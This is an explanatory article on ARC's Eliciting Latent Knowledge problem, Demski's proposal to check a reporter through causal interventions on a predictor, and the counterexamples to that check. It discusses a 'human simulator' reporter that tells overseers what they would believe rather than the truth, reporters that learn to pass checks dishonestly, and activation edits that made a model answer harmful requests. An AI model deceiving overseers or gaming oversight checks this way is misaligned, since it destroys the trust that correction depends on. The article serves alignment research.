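# Using a reporter's answers to define causal interventions on a predictor: an ELK proposal and its counterexamples

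## What problem was the proposal meant to solve?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has inferred about events its human overseers cannot see. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning advanced AI with human intentions, described the problem in December 2021 and soon afterwards offered prizes for ideas. One prize went to Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, who proposed to test a system's answers by altering its internal state, rerunning it and checking whether its other answers change as they should.

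Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The building has too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI is built around a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show if the AI carries out a candidate plan, given the video so far. People rate the forecast videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for a plan whose forecast would get a high rating.

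But the ratings depend on what the camera shows, and the owner cares about the diamond itself. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false image while a thief walks out, can earn the same rating as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation to forecast correctly that a tampered camera will keep showing a diamond, and in that sense it "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally and work from clear cases instead. They would rather not rely on people adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it, though extra cameras would help for a while.

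The alternative is to add a model, called a reporter, that reads the predictor's latent state (its internal variables while it processes one input) and answers questions in human language, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can supply correct answers only for events they can understand, so the reporter is trained on those events in the hope that it will also answer correctly about the rest.

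### Two reporters with the same training score

To show how that hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. This is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable comes with a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its parents (the variables with arrows into it). Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

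P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

The predictor takes the first part of the video and the plan as given and computes the probabilities of the values of all its other variables. These include the second part of the video, which it is meant to forecast. The human overseer also has a Bayes net, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for each point in space, representing what occupies it, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

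ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which computes each human variable from the predictor's variables. To report where the diamond is, it searches the points in space for the diamond and picks the human's option that covers that location. ARC wants to avoid a human simulator, which takes only the plan and the video, including the forecast part, from the predictor. It then runs the human's inference on them and gives the answer a human would have reached.

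ARC gives a numerical example of the gap. A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. The plan repeatedly accesses one location in memory, which looks innocent but can corrupt neighbouring memory and eventually the camera. Given these accesses, the predictor's net assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence. The human's net has no link from the memory accesses to the camera and assigns 1% to both. If the forecast video shows the diamond in place, the human's figures give each explanation about half the weight. The predictor's figures imply that tampering has occurred in about 99% of such cases, if the two events are independent.

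With tampering that leaves no trace a human could recognise, the two reporters flatly contradict each other:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Could it be in the training set? | Direct translator: is the diamond in the room? | Human simulator: is the diamond in the room? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
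| A robber takes it after clumsy, visible tampering | Diamond, with obvious signs of a trick | Yes | No | No |
| A robber takes it after undetectable tampering | Diamond | No, because no human could label it correctly | No | Yes |

Reporters that give the same answers on the training set get the same score, so it is unclear which one training would find. If the human labels contain mistakes, the problem is worse, because the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and so scores higher.

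Better labels rule out some bad reporters but not all of them. Suppose one person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels the video. A reporter that simulates the watcher will get some answers wrong. But a reporter could do the best inference possible in the human's net, checking for every trick a person might have thought of, and it would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It would fail only on tricks beyond human understanding, such as one that exploits an undiscovered fact about transistors, and nobody can label examples of those. ARC applies the same reasoning to people who have AI assistants, in which case "human simulator" also covers a reporter that simulates the best understanding people could reach with the computing power available.

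### What a theorem rules out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the tie between the two reporters as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model training with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for an agent's decisions and for the utilities that score the result. The decision D is an answer to a question about some variable Y. An evaluator forms a best guess E about Y, and the agent earns a point when D equals E. An answer counts as honest if it is the most probable value of Y under the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. The paper's counterpart of the human simulator is called an "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person.

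The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of agreeing with the evaluator, E. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions, the same behaviour is optimal for both goals there. If the evaluator makes mistakes in other conditions, an agent that pursues agreement everywhere (an "evaluation simulator") will perform perfectly in training and then repeat those mistakes. A training strategy is "indifferent" if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of the agents that perform optimally in training. Such a strategy may therefore produce an evaluation simulator. A companion theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. In that case, under some technical conditions, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

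The theorem depends largely on the word "indifferent". If nothing in training separates the two agents, it follows quickly that training may produce the wrong one. The theorem is useful mainly because it specifies the assumption required. It shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's picture of the world contains the same variables as the world itself, and that every question names one of those variables in a language the agent and developers share. This excludes what ARC calls ontology mismatch, where the predictor's variables do not correspond to human concepts such as "diamond". The omission does not weaken the impossibility result, which holds even in this easier setting. But anyone who tries to find the part of a predictor that represents the diamond immediately faces the mismatch, and the theorem does not show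 how hard that problem is.

Demski's check uses the predictor's internal variables, so it falls outside the theorem's premise. In the formal model, an agent is a map from circumstances to behaviour, and the training objective depends only on what developers can observe. Two agents that behave alike in training therefore get the same score. A procedure that also alters the predictor's internal variables and scores the reporter's response could give them different scores, and so would no longer be indifferent between them. The theorem does not establish whether the honest reporter would get the better score. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had reached a similar view informally by early 2022. The contest rules in its *Prizes for ELK proposals* advised entrants that better data alone would probably not be enough and that they would need to "open up the black box".

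### How ARC decides that an idea has failed

ARC tests such ideas with a two-role game, and one researcher can play both roles. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker responds with a test case, specifying how the predictor works inside and what the humans understand. The breaker also describes a dishonest reporter that the strategy could produce in that case. The builder can reply that the case contradicts itself, or that training would find the honest reporter instead. If neither reply holds up, the builder needs a new strategy.

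The breaker does not have to show that the case is likely. Nobody expects a real neural network to be one large Bayes net, but a network might reason that way about some things some of the time, so a strategy that fails on such a predictor counts as having failed. The failure must be flagrant, however, meaning that the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and there is good reason to think it knows better, as when its forecast depends on the theft that its answer denies.

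ARC sets this severe standard mostly because of timing. A method that relies on people being able to follow what an AI is doing may work well until the AI overtakes them in some domain, then break down with little time left to find another. In an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano adds the practical reason that it is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to establish how it behaves in practice, so research on paper can go through many ideas quickly. He put the chance of finding a strategy that survives this test at 25–50%, and listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method. He answered the complaint that real networks do not learn anything as tidy as his examples by arguing that a technique which fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning. That seems a fair reason to study the simple cases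 first, but a counterexample still does not show how often the failure would happen.

### The robber who secures the camera first

Because data could not separate the two reporters, ARC turned to penalties on how a reporter computes its answers. A penalty on complexity favors the direct translator as long as its dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts is shorter than the model of human reasoning that the human simulator must contain. If the predictor's net is large and strange enough, the dictionary becomes longer than that model, and the penalty favors the human simulator. A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, since a direct translator may have to look up an enormous number of variables to answer one question.

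The next idea was to penalise a reporter for reading "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the forecast video last, so a reporter that needs the video is suspicious. An honest reporter should be able to read the variables for the diamond itself, which the predictor computes before the video. Christiano and colleagues proposed letting the reporter choose which variables to read and penalising it for all the computation needed to produce them. They also penalised the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could minimise its penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing all the computation itself.

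In their favourable example, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. Much later, the screen rips. If the predictor works through events roughly in the order they happen, the direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, because whether a human would notice depends on the rip. It therefore reads further downstream and incurs a larger penalty.

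The penalty fails if the story changes slightly. Suppose the robber first tampers with the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if the theft can go undetected. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, it has determined what the human will believe but not yet what will happen to the diamond. Now consider a reporter that answers "yes" and stops reading as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will stay in the room or that a human will think so. It stops earlier than the direct translator, so its penalty is smaller. It is just as accurate in training, where people are never fooled. If stopping early ever saves computation on the training examples, training can favour this reporter, which will then report a stolen diamond as safe.

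The downstream penalty depends on the predictor's internal workings, so the impossibility theorem does not cover it either. It still fails because it measures how early a reporter can stop reading, and early variables can determine a human's belief just as they can determine a fact about the diamond.

ARC wrote this weakness into the contest rules. Entrants had to assume that a model might be able to predict a human's mistaken belief before it could work out the truth, along with every other difficulty ARC had described. A proposal did not have to solve ELK to win a prize, but it had to handle all of these difficulties and force the breaker to come up with something new. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Demski is the only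 prizewinner listed under using the reporter to define causal interventions, though the list covers only winners and other entrants may have had the same idea.

The Alignment Research Center presented Demski's idea as another way to use the intuition behind the downstream penalty, that an honest reporter reads the causes of the picture. His notes, *ELK Thought Dump*, treat semantics, the ascribing of meaning, as the central problem in ELK. An intervention can test meaning causally. If some part of the predictor's state really stands for the diamond, changing it should also change whatever depends on the diamond.

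## How does the check work, and why might it expose a dishonest reporter?

Demski's notes approach meaning through the older question of when a physical object counts as carrying out a particular computation. Their answer is what Demski calls counterfactual correspondence. A causal model corresponds to some part of reality if, under a proposed translation between them, interventions on the two have matching consequences. Intervening on the model and then translating the result should give the same outcome as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the real thing.

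A computer model of a hurricane, for example, might use one memory location to store the air pressure at one place. If a programmer changes that number, the simulated storm should change roughly as the real storm would if the pressure at that place changed. The match can be approximate, because people can talk about hurricanes even when they are partly wrong about what causes what.

The most direct use of this idea in ELK would be to search the predictor for a part that reacts to interventions as a diamond would. Demski rejected that version because a program can reason about a model without running it forward, so the order of its computation need not follow the order of causes. He wanted to compare the predictor's beliefs about what would happen under an intervention with people's beliefs. But nobody knows how to read the predictor's beliefs, so his next version, "internal agreement", uses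 the reporter to do it.

Under internal agreement, the reporter learns to modify the predictor as well as to answer questions about it. Given a question and an answer, it must make the predictor reason as if someone had intervened to make that answer true. Later, the reporter must answer each question from the predictor's state alone, without being told which intervention is in force or seeing its other answers. People then compare its answers with what their own model of the world implies, both in ordinary training cases and under random interventions.

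Demski expected the comparison to give some useful information even though he did not treat the human model as the standard of truth. Without access to the truth, he saw no better standard.

### The procedure step by step

The Alignment Research Center described a more specific procedure. Here, z is the predictor's latent state, and R(z, Q) is the reporter's answer to question Q when it reads z.

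1. Run the predictor on a case from the data to get z, and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a question Q and a different answer A, either at random or at the person's suggestion.
3. Find the smallest change d to the latent state for which R(z + d, Q) = A.
4. Hold the changed variables at their new values and recompute everything downstream of them. Call the resulting state z*.
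5. Ask the reporter further questions Q₁, …, Qₖ about the new state, which gives the answers R(z*, Q₁), …, R(z*, Qₖ).
6. Ask the person whether those answers are plausible.

The plus sign in step 3 means that some variables take new values. One way to measure the size of the change is to count them. ARC thought the procedure made most sense for a predictor that literally does inference in a Bayes net, though people could try to extend it to other models.

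An ordinary causal intervention starts from a known variable. Here nobody knows which of the predictor's variables represents the diamond, so it has to be found from the reporter's answers, which is how the reporter "defines" the intervention. The change must be small because an honest reporter would say the diamond is missing in many states, including one in which an earthquake has flattened the building. In a net with a single variable for the diamond, the smallest change should alter that variable and not its causes.

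### A missing diamond and a robber

Some invented figures show how the two reporters could come apart. Suppose the camera sees only the pedestal and shows it faithfully. Given the plan and the first part of the video, a robber enters the building with probability 0.1. The diamond goes missing with probability 0.5 if a robber enters and 0.01 otherwise, so that

P(missing) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059

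The predictor therefore assigns a 5.9% probability to a video of an empty pedestal. Suppose also that the human's net contains the same figures and that reporters answer with probabilities.

Before any intervention, both reporters put the chance of a robber at 0.1. The direct translator reads the figure from the predictor. The human simulator gets there by working out what a viewer would conclude from each possible video. From an empty pedestal, the viewer would infer

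P(robber | missing) = (0.1 × 0.5) / 0.059 ≈ 0.85

A viewer who saw a video with the diamond in place would infer a probability of about 0.05. The average of the viewer's two estimates, weighted by the probability of each video, is again 0.1, so this question does not distinguish the reporters.

Now the person chooses the counterfactual "the diamond is missing". With the direct translator, the smallest change sets the predictor's diamond variable to "missing". Recomputing what is downstream produces a video of an empty pedestal. The robber variable is upstream, so it keeps its old value. In the product of tables that defines the net, the intervention removes the table that links the diamond to the robber:

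- before: P(robber) × P(missing | robber) × P(video | missing)
- after: P(robber) × P(video | missing), with "missing" fixed as true

The human simulator reads only the plan and the video. Changing the diamond variable does not affect its answer in step 3, because the predictor has not yet recomputed the video, so the search has to edit the video directly. The predictor computes nothing else from the video, so its own variables for the diamond and the robber don't change. The human simulator then sees an empty pedestal and infers that there was a robber.

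| Question | Both reporters, before | Direct translator, after | Human simulator, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond missing? | 0.059 | 1 | 1 |
| Does the video show an empty pedestal? | 0.059 | 1 | 1 |
| Did a robber enter? | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.85 |

The person can see that something is wrong with the last figure. Removing the diamond by hand should change the effects of its absence, such as the video, but it cannot make an earlier break-in more likely. The human simulator has conditioned on the missing diamond, which means it has treated the absence as evidence and revised its estimate of the causes. Recomputing the video before running the search would not fix this. Changing the diamond variable would then be enough to change the simulator's answer about the diamond, but the simulator would still infer a robber from the empty pedestal.

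The person has to judge whether the answers are plausible as results of this particular intervention. As an ordinary story, the human simulator's answers are more believable, because a robber is the most likely explanation for a missing diamond. A judge who asked only whether the answers fit together could therefore penalise the honest reporter.

The pattern of changes also makes this test stricter than one that rewards a reporter for being sensitive to the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center gave only honourable mentions to proposals for the simpler test, because a dishonest reporter can pass it by using the latent state as a random number to pick a possible world that fits the video. Its answers then vary with the state but are unrelated to what happened.

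The robber question could expose this reporter too. If it picks possible worlds according to the human's probabilities, about 85% of those it picks with a missing diamond will contain a robber. Changing the random number until the reporter answers "missing" will therefore usually select a world that also contains a robber, unless the search is biased towards worlds without one.

### When people are wrong about causes

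The calculation assumed that the person knows which way the arrow between the robber and the diamond points. Observation alone may not reveal the direction. A second net could have the arrow running from the missing diamond to the robber, perhaps because the guards leave once the diamond has gone. With suitable probability tables, this net gives the same probability as the first to every combination of robber, diamond and video. The two nets differ only under intervention, where removing the diamond in the second net raises the chance of a robber to 0.85.

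Demski's remedy was to represent people's uncertainty about causes and average the penalty over the possibilities:

expected penalty = sum over causal models G of P(G) × (mismatch between the reporter's answers and G)

Suppose people give 80% of the weight to the first net and 20% to the reversed one, and measure the mismatch by the gap in the robber figure. If the first net is right, the direct translator's expected penalty is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the human simulator's is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. On this question, the direct translator has the lower expected penalty as long as people give the correct net more than half the weight.

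Averaging helps much less when people have not thought of the right causal model. In ARC's numerical example, only the predictor's net links repeated memory accesses to camera tampering. If a person takes a harmless plan and sets "the plan accesses this location repeatedly" to true, the direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering, while the person expects the figure to stay at 1%. The direct translator therefore incurs a penalty for honestly reporting the effect of a link that is in the predictor's net but that people don't know about.

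Demski acknowledged that the basic version fails if the predictor has better causal models than people do. This is awkward because people most want the predictor's knowledge in those cases. The penalty could still favour the direct translator overall if most interventions involve causes that people understand, such as robbers and missing diamonds. One could then hope that a reporter selected for honesty about familiar causes stays honest about unfamiliar ones.

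### Keeping the counterfactual from the reporter

The robber question exposes a human simulator only if the simulator has no information about the intervention. If it had that information, it could make the same intervention in the human's net and answer 0.1, as the person expects. Demski therefore specified that nobody tells the reporter which counterfactual applies. The person then has information that a reporter cannot get by imitating someone who has only watched the video.

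This advantage matters most when the video does not change. For example, the person can start with a case in which the diamond plainly stays in the vault, then ask for a state of the predictor in which a thief has stolen it but the camera still shows the same picture. She knows the diamond is gone because she specified it. A reporter that works out what a viewer would believe will say the diamond is safe, and she can mark the answer wrong.

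ARC had earlier proposed having the vault's operator try to fool a second person, but this covered only tricks the operator could think of. With the counterfactual, nobody has to devise a trick. A person can ask for a state in which the diamond is gone and the video is unchanged without understanding an undiscovered fact about transistors that a trick might rely on. Inferring more from the video does not help the human simulator, because the video is the same whether or not the diamond is there.

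The person's extra knowledge covers only the answer she specified and what follows from it in her own net. She can mark "the diamond is safe" as wrong, but may be unable to judge an account of how the thief defeated the camera. The check also requires the predictor to be able to represent a theft that leaves the picture unchanged, though any predictor that can foresee such thefts already does this.

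In ARC's procedure, this test would show up as a failed search. A human simulator's answer depends only on the plan and the video. If both must stay fixed, no change d will turn its answer into "the diamond is gone", so step 3 has no solution. With a direct translator, step 3 would have a solution. The person hears the false answer "safe" only if the change comes from something other than a search through that reporter's own answers, as in Demski's version.

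The counterfactual may be hard to keep secret in either version, because the reporter reads the altered state, which could contain a note about the intervention.

### Who makes the change

In Demski's version the reporter makes the change, so it must be able to propose changes to the predictor as well as answer questions. It could be a network with one output for each task. Training would apply a proposed change, ask the question again, and correct the output that proposed the change if the answer was not the one requested. The altered states would then provide counterfactual questions for training the output that answers questions.

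This arrangement tests a reporter's understanding of the predictor more directly. A reporter that has only learned to imitate a viewer may be unable to remove a diamond from the predictor's state without disturbing other things, and people could notice the side effects. But the proposals have to be updated as the reporter's answers change during training, which seems inefficient. The two outputs are also trained together, and nothing guarantees that a proposed change is the smallest one available.

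ARC's version requires the reporter only to answer questions. A separate search tries different changes to the predictor until the reporter gives the requested answer. The search can start afresh whenever the reporter changes, but it may take a lot of computation because it has to explore the state of a very large model for every counterfactual.

A search also shows how large a change each reporter needs. In the robber example, the direct translator needs a change to one variable. If the pedestal fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels for 240 frames, the human simulator may need changes to as many as 2.4 million pixel values. Training could penalise reporters that need large changes. This would favour the direct translator less if the predictor has a separate variable for every point in space, because removing the diamond would then also mean changing many variables.

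Changing only the predictor's inputs, which are the plan and the first part of the video, would avoid directly editing its internal state. Any effect produced through the inputs can also be produced by changing the state, but some states do not correspond to any input. For example, no input produces a state in which the diamond is missing and the chance of a robber has stayed at 0.1. Making the diamond go missing through the inputs would require a plan or an opening scene that leads to its loss. The causes would then change too, and an honest reporter would say so, which removes the contrast between 0.1 and 0.85. Changing the inputs is close to adding more training examples, and people would again have to work out for themselves what happened in each one.

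### Penalty or audit

People could apply the check throughout training or keep it for the end. Demski described a penalty during training, which would add a second term to the reporter's score:

total loss = error on human-labelled questions + λ × implausibility under interventions

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. In an audit, by contrast, people would train the reporter on labelled questions alone and then try a range of counterfactuals on the finished model. If it failed, they would discard it and start again, since they could not tell from a failed audit how to improve the reporter.

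The two uses are closely related. A precise method for telling a direct translator from a human simulator can become a penalty, and any penalty can also serve as a test of finished models. Most of the difficulty in both uses is finding a reliable method.

A training penalty rewards any reporter that passes the check, including one that has learned to recognise the check and behave well during it. An audit has a clear advantage because it tests a reporter trained without that incentive. But if people audit enough reporters, they are still selecting for models that pass, for whatever reason.

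The audit's main weakness is that it can only choose among the reporters that training produces. Suppose one training run in a thousand yields a direct translator, which always passes, and the audit catches 99% of human simulators. The chance that a reporter which passes is honest is then

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

More than nine in ten of the reporters that pass would be human simulators, even though the audit makes few mistakes. If direct translators made up half of all reporters, people could be about 99% confident that a reporter that passed the same audit was a direct translator. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made a related point about proposals to train many reporters and keep those that agree: most of the difficulty is in getting even one direct translator into the group. In ARC's difficult cases, the human simulator is simpler and faster than the direct translator,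 and it has many variants that differ only on questions outside the training set. Training may produce one of these variants every time. A penalty might change what training produces, so it is more useful than an audit in those cases, despite the greater risk of teaching a reporter to pass the check dishonestly.

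## What if no small change to the predictor matches a change in one answer?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes finding the smallest change to the predictor's latent state that makes the reporter give a chosen answer. In the robber example, this meant resetting one variable, because the predictor had a variable for the diamond. ARC's first counterexample concerns predictors with no such variable.

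A reporter is "local" if its answer to each question depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. For a question Q, let S be that set and z_S the values of the variables in it. Then

R(z, Q) = g(z_S)

for some function g, with the same S for every input. A search for the counterfactual can ignore everything outside S. If S contains ten variables that are each on or off, there are only 1,024 settings to try. The search can still return an edit nobody wanted. If the sets for "Is the diamond missing?" and "Did a robber enter?" overlap, one change may alter both answers directly, and a person could mistake the second change for an effect of the first.

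Some predictors would suit a local reporter. For example, if a predictor simulates the vault point by point, the variables for the space around the pedestal are always in the same place. ARC doubts that predictors in general keep such variables in a fixed place.

### A predictor that keeps a list

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. A claim's position in the list depends on what the predictor detected first, or on minor details. In one video, the diamond's location might be entry 3. In another, a delivery van arrives first, so entry 3 describes the van and the diamond's location is entry 212. A reporter that reads only entry 3 would then answer questions about the diamond using information about the van.

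The direct translator has to search the list, so it isn't local. The human simulator is local, because it reads only the plan and the video, which can stay in the same place. Requiring reporters to be local would therefore exclude the honest reporter and keep the dishonest one, unless the rule also limited S to fewer variables than the video contains. Letting the reporter choose where to read brings back the problem of the robber who secures the camera first.

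Editing the list is harder than reading it. Suppose three of the entries, put into English, are:

1. At noon the diamond was on the pedestal.
2. Nobody has touched the pedestal since noon.
3. The diamond is on the pedestal.

A person asks for a state in which the diamond is missing. The smallest edit adds "not" to entry 3, and a reporter that checks only for a direct statement will then give the requested answer. But entries 1 and 2 still imply that the diamond is there. When the predictor continues from the edited list, it may use them to derive the original entry 3 again and forecast a video with the diamond in place. A reporter that bases its answer on everything the list implies may not change its answer.

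For that reporter, the edit has to be larger. It could negate entries 2 and 3, so that somebody has touched the pedestal, or entries 1 and 3, so that the diamond was already gone at noon. Both edits change two entries, but they lead to different answers about what happened. The person asked for an intervention in which the diamond disappears and its history stays the same, and neither edit does that. In a Bayes net, an intervention could remove the table linking the diamond to its causes, but the list has no such table because the predictor may combine any entries with any others.

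With hundreds of relevant entries, the edit becomes very large, and someone has to decide which entries describe causes and should stay fixed, and which describe effects and should be recomputed. Counting changes doesn't settle this because, as ARC pointed out about a different proposal, inserting "not" barely alters a sentence but can greatly alter the world it describes.

ARC concluded that the check is much harder to justify without locality, and that none of the available definitions of an intervention works. The list predictor leaves people without a definite edit to test reporters with, and an honest reporter may fail under whichever edit they choose. This predictor doesn't by itself provide a dishonest reporter that passes the check, but ARC's second counterexample adds a dishonest reporter that detects the edit. ARC gave no evidence that such predictors are likely, and the rules of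 its game did not require any. The case doesn't seem far-fetched, though, because a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers keeps something like such a list.

### When inference runs against the order of causes

Demski's own difficulty would remain even if every fact had a fixed place. A program that simulates events forward computes causes before effects, so an edit to one variable spreads much as it would in the world. But a predictor must also infer past events from present observations, and when it does, it computes the effect before the cause.

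Suppose the first part of the video shows a broken window. A robber enters with probability 0.1, and the window breaks with probability 0.8 if a robber enters and 0.02 otherwise. From the broken window, the predictor infers

P(robber | broken) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.82

If someone edits the window variable to "intact" and reruns everything the predictor computes from it, the chance of a robber falls to about 0.02. It should stay at 0.82, because mending a window doesn't remove a robber from the building. Setting the robber variable to "absent" fails too, because the predictor computed the window variable first, so the window stays broken.

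This is a problem for the check because the direct translator now makes the mistake that was supposed to expose the human simulator. It faithfully reports the beliefs of a predictor that has treated the mended window as evidence, and a person who knows about windows and robbers will give it a lower score.

Even a predictor that uses a causal Bayes net can have the same problem. Demski's example is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that start with a guess about every variable and repeatedly revise the guesses. In a common version, each revision to a variable takes account of its causes and effects. If someone holds the window at "intact" while the revisions continue, the guess about the robber adjusts to fit. To get a true intervention, they would also have to remove the table that links the window to the robber. ARC's instruction to recompute whatever is downstream in the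 predictor's computation does not remove that table.

Demski's "internal agreement" version tries to avoid the problem by letting the reporter choose how to modify the predictor. For the mended window, the reporter could set the window to "intact" and also hold the chance of a robber at 0.82. With the list predictor, it could add the sentence "A glazier replaced the window after the break-in" and let the predictor work out the consequences. The order of computation then no longer has to match the order of causes. However, people no longer have an independent rule for what counts as a proper edit, so they have to judge the edit by the reporter's later answers. A sentence that describes the intervention is also very similar to a note that a dishonest reporter could read.

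Averaging the penalty over plausible causal models doesn't help here, because mending windows doesn't remove robbers in any of them. If the edit follows the order of computation, the direct translator still gets the full penalty for the gap between 0.82 and 0.02.

### Can a flexible enough translation match anything?

Researchers studying causal abstraction use a test much like Demski's counterfactual correspondence to decide whether a neural network implements a simpler algorithm. An alignment map translates between the two by converting the network's activations into new coordinates and assigning some of these to each variable in the algorithm.

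To test a map between an algorithm's variables and a network's coordinates, researchers run the network on one input, replace the coordinates for one variable with the values they take on another input, and let the network finish. They make the same swap in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may be as complicated as one likes, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

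- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right outputs for the task when nobody intervenes.

The theorem covers interventions that use values arising from real inputs, as in the swaps above. Roughly, if the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute from them what the algorithm would output and select activations that produce that output. The map then does computation that the network was supposed to have done.

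The experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. One task was a yes-or-no judgment of whether the items in two pairs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. On small networks with random, untrained weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet a non-linear map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. A linear map came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

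A reporter is also a translation between a network and a simpler model, so the same doubt applies to an unrestricted reporter. If its answers match people's causal model under every intervention they try, the match may come from the reporter's own computation. Restricting the reporter to simple translations would make a match more informative, but would probably rule out the direct translator for something like the list predictor. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how complex such a translation should be.

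The theorem doesn't apply directly to ELK because it assumes that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs when nobody intervenes, whereas the human model and the predictor disagree about undetectable tampering. It also doesn't establish whether training would find the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested a non-linear map on sentences containing names that were not in its training data, the map failed. New test cases can therefore expose a translation that only fits its training data. They are less useful for detecting a human simulator, which generalises well to any case in which people are not fooled.

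### Editing a model through a trained reader

Researchers have also built models that read activations and used them to make edits, similar to how ARC's procedure uses a reporter. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a language model, the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extended the training to more varied data so that the reader could answer questions unlike those it was trained on.

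To make an edit with the decoder, one chooses a question and the answer one wants. One then calculates how the activations h should change to make that answer more probable, and takes repeated small steps in that direction:

h ← h + η ∇ log P(answer | h, question)

Here η is the size of a step and ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase. This would be a practical way to do the search in ARC's procedure. However, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's 2026 version of *LatentQA* uses the correction to update the model's weights, so it changes how the model handles every input. K-Steer, a method described in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), edits the activations themselves, but it uses a classifier that recognises behaviours instead of a reader that answers questions.

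The edits worked to varying degrees. When Pan and colleagues used the decoder to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less biased, the share of sentence pairs in which the model found the stereotyped version more likely fell from 64.3% to 60.9%. One set of edits that gave the model malicious personas had a much larger effect. The model then answered all 30 harmful requests in a test, having answered none when simply prompted. Pan and colleagues took the success of such edits as evidence that the decoder reads concepts correctly, an argument much like Demski's. This success is some evidence, but an edit can push a model towards an output without changing what the model represents about the situation.

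In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) edited activations by changing text descriptions of them. One model describes an activation, and a second rebuilds the activation from the description. The second model rebuilds an activation from both the original and the changed description, and the difference between the two activations gives the direction of the edit. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some completions were odd. The researchers suggested that the plan might be spread across several tokens or matter more at another layer, which would be a mild form of ARC's non-locality.

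Their other example is closer to Demski's check. A system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. The edited word did not name the output, so the edit probably changed something the model used to choose its answer.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, averaged edits of this kind from 35 points in one piece of mathematical reasoning to make a small model spend less time checking its work. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model wrote 45.8% less text and lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy. On competition problems it lost 3 to 7 points, because the edit suppressed useful checks along with useless ones. The added vector was as long as the activation, so the change was hardly minimal. The descriptions were also less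 reliable on reasoning, where the rebuilt activations captured only 30% of the variation, compared with 63% on web and chat text.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examines whether such edits change a fact that the model goes on to use. The researchers trained language models to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. They then altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. One model applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, versus about 2% for comparable edits elsewhere in the same activation. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, as it should if the edit altered a real variable.

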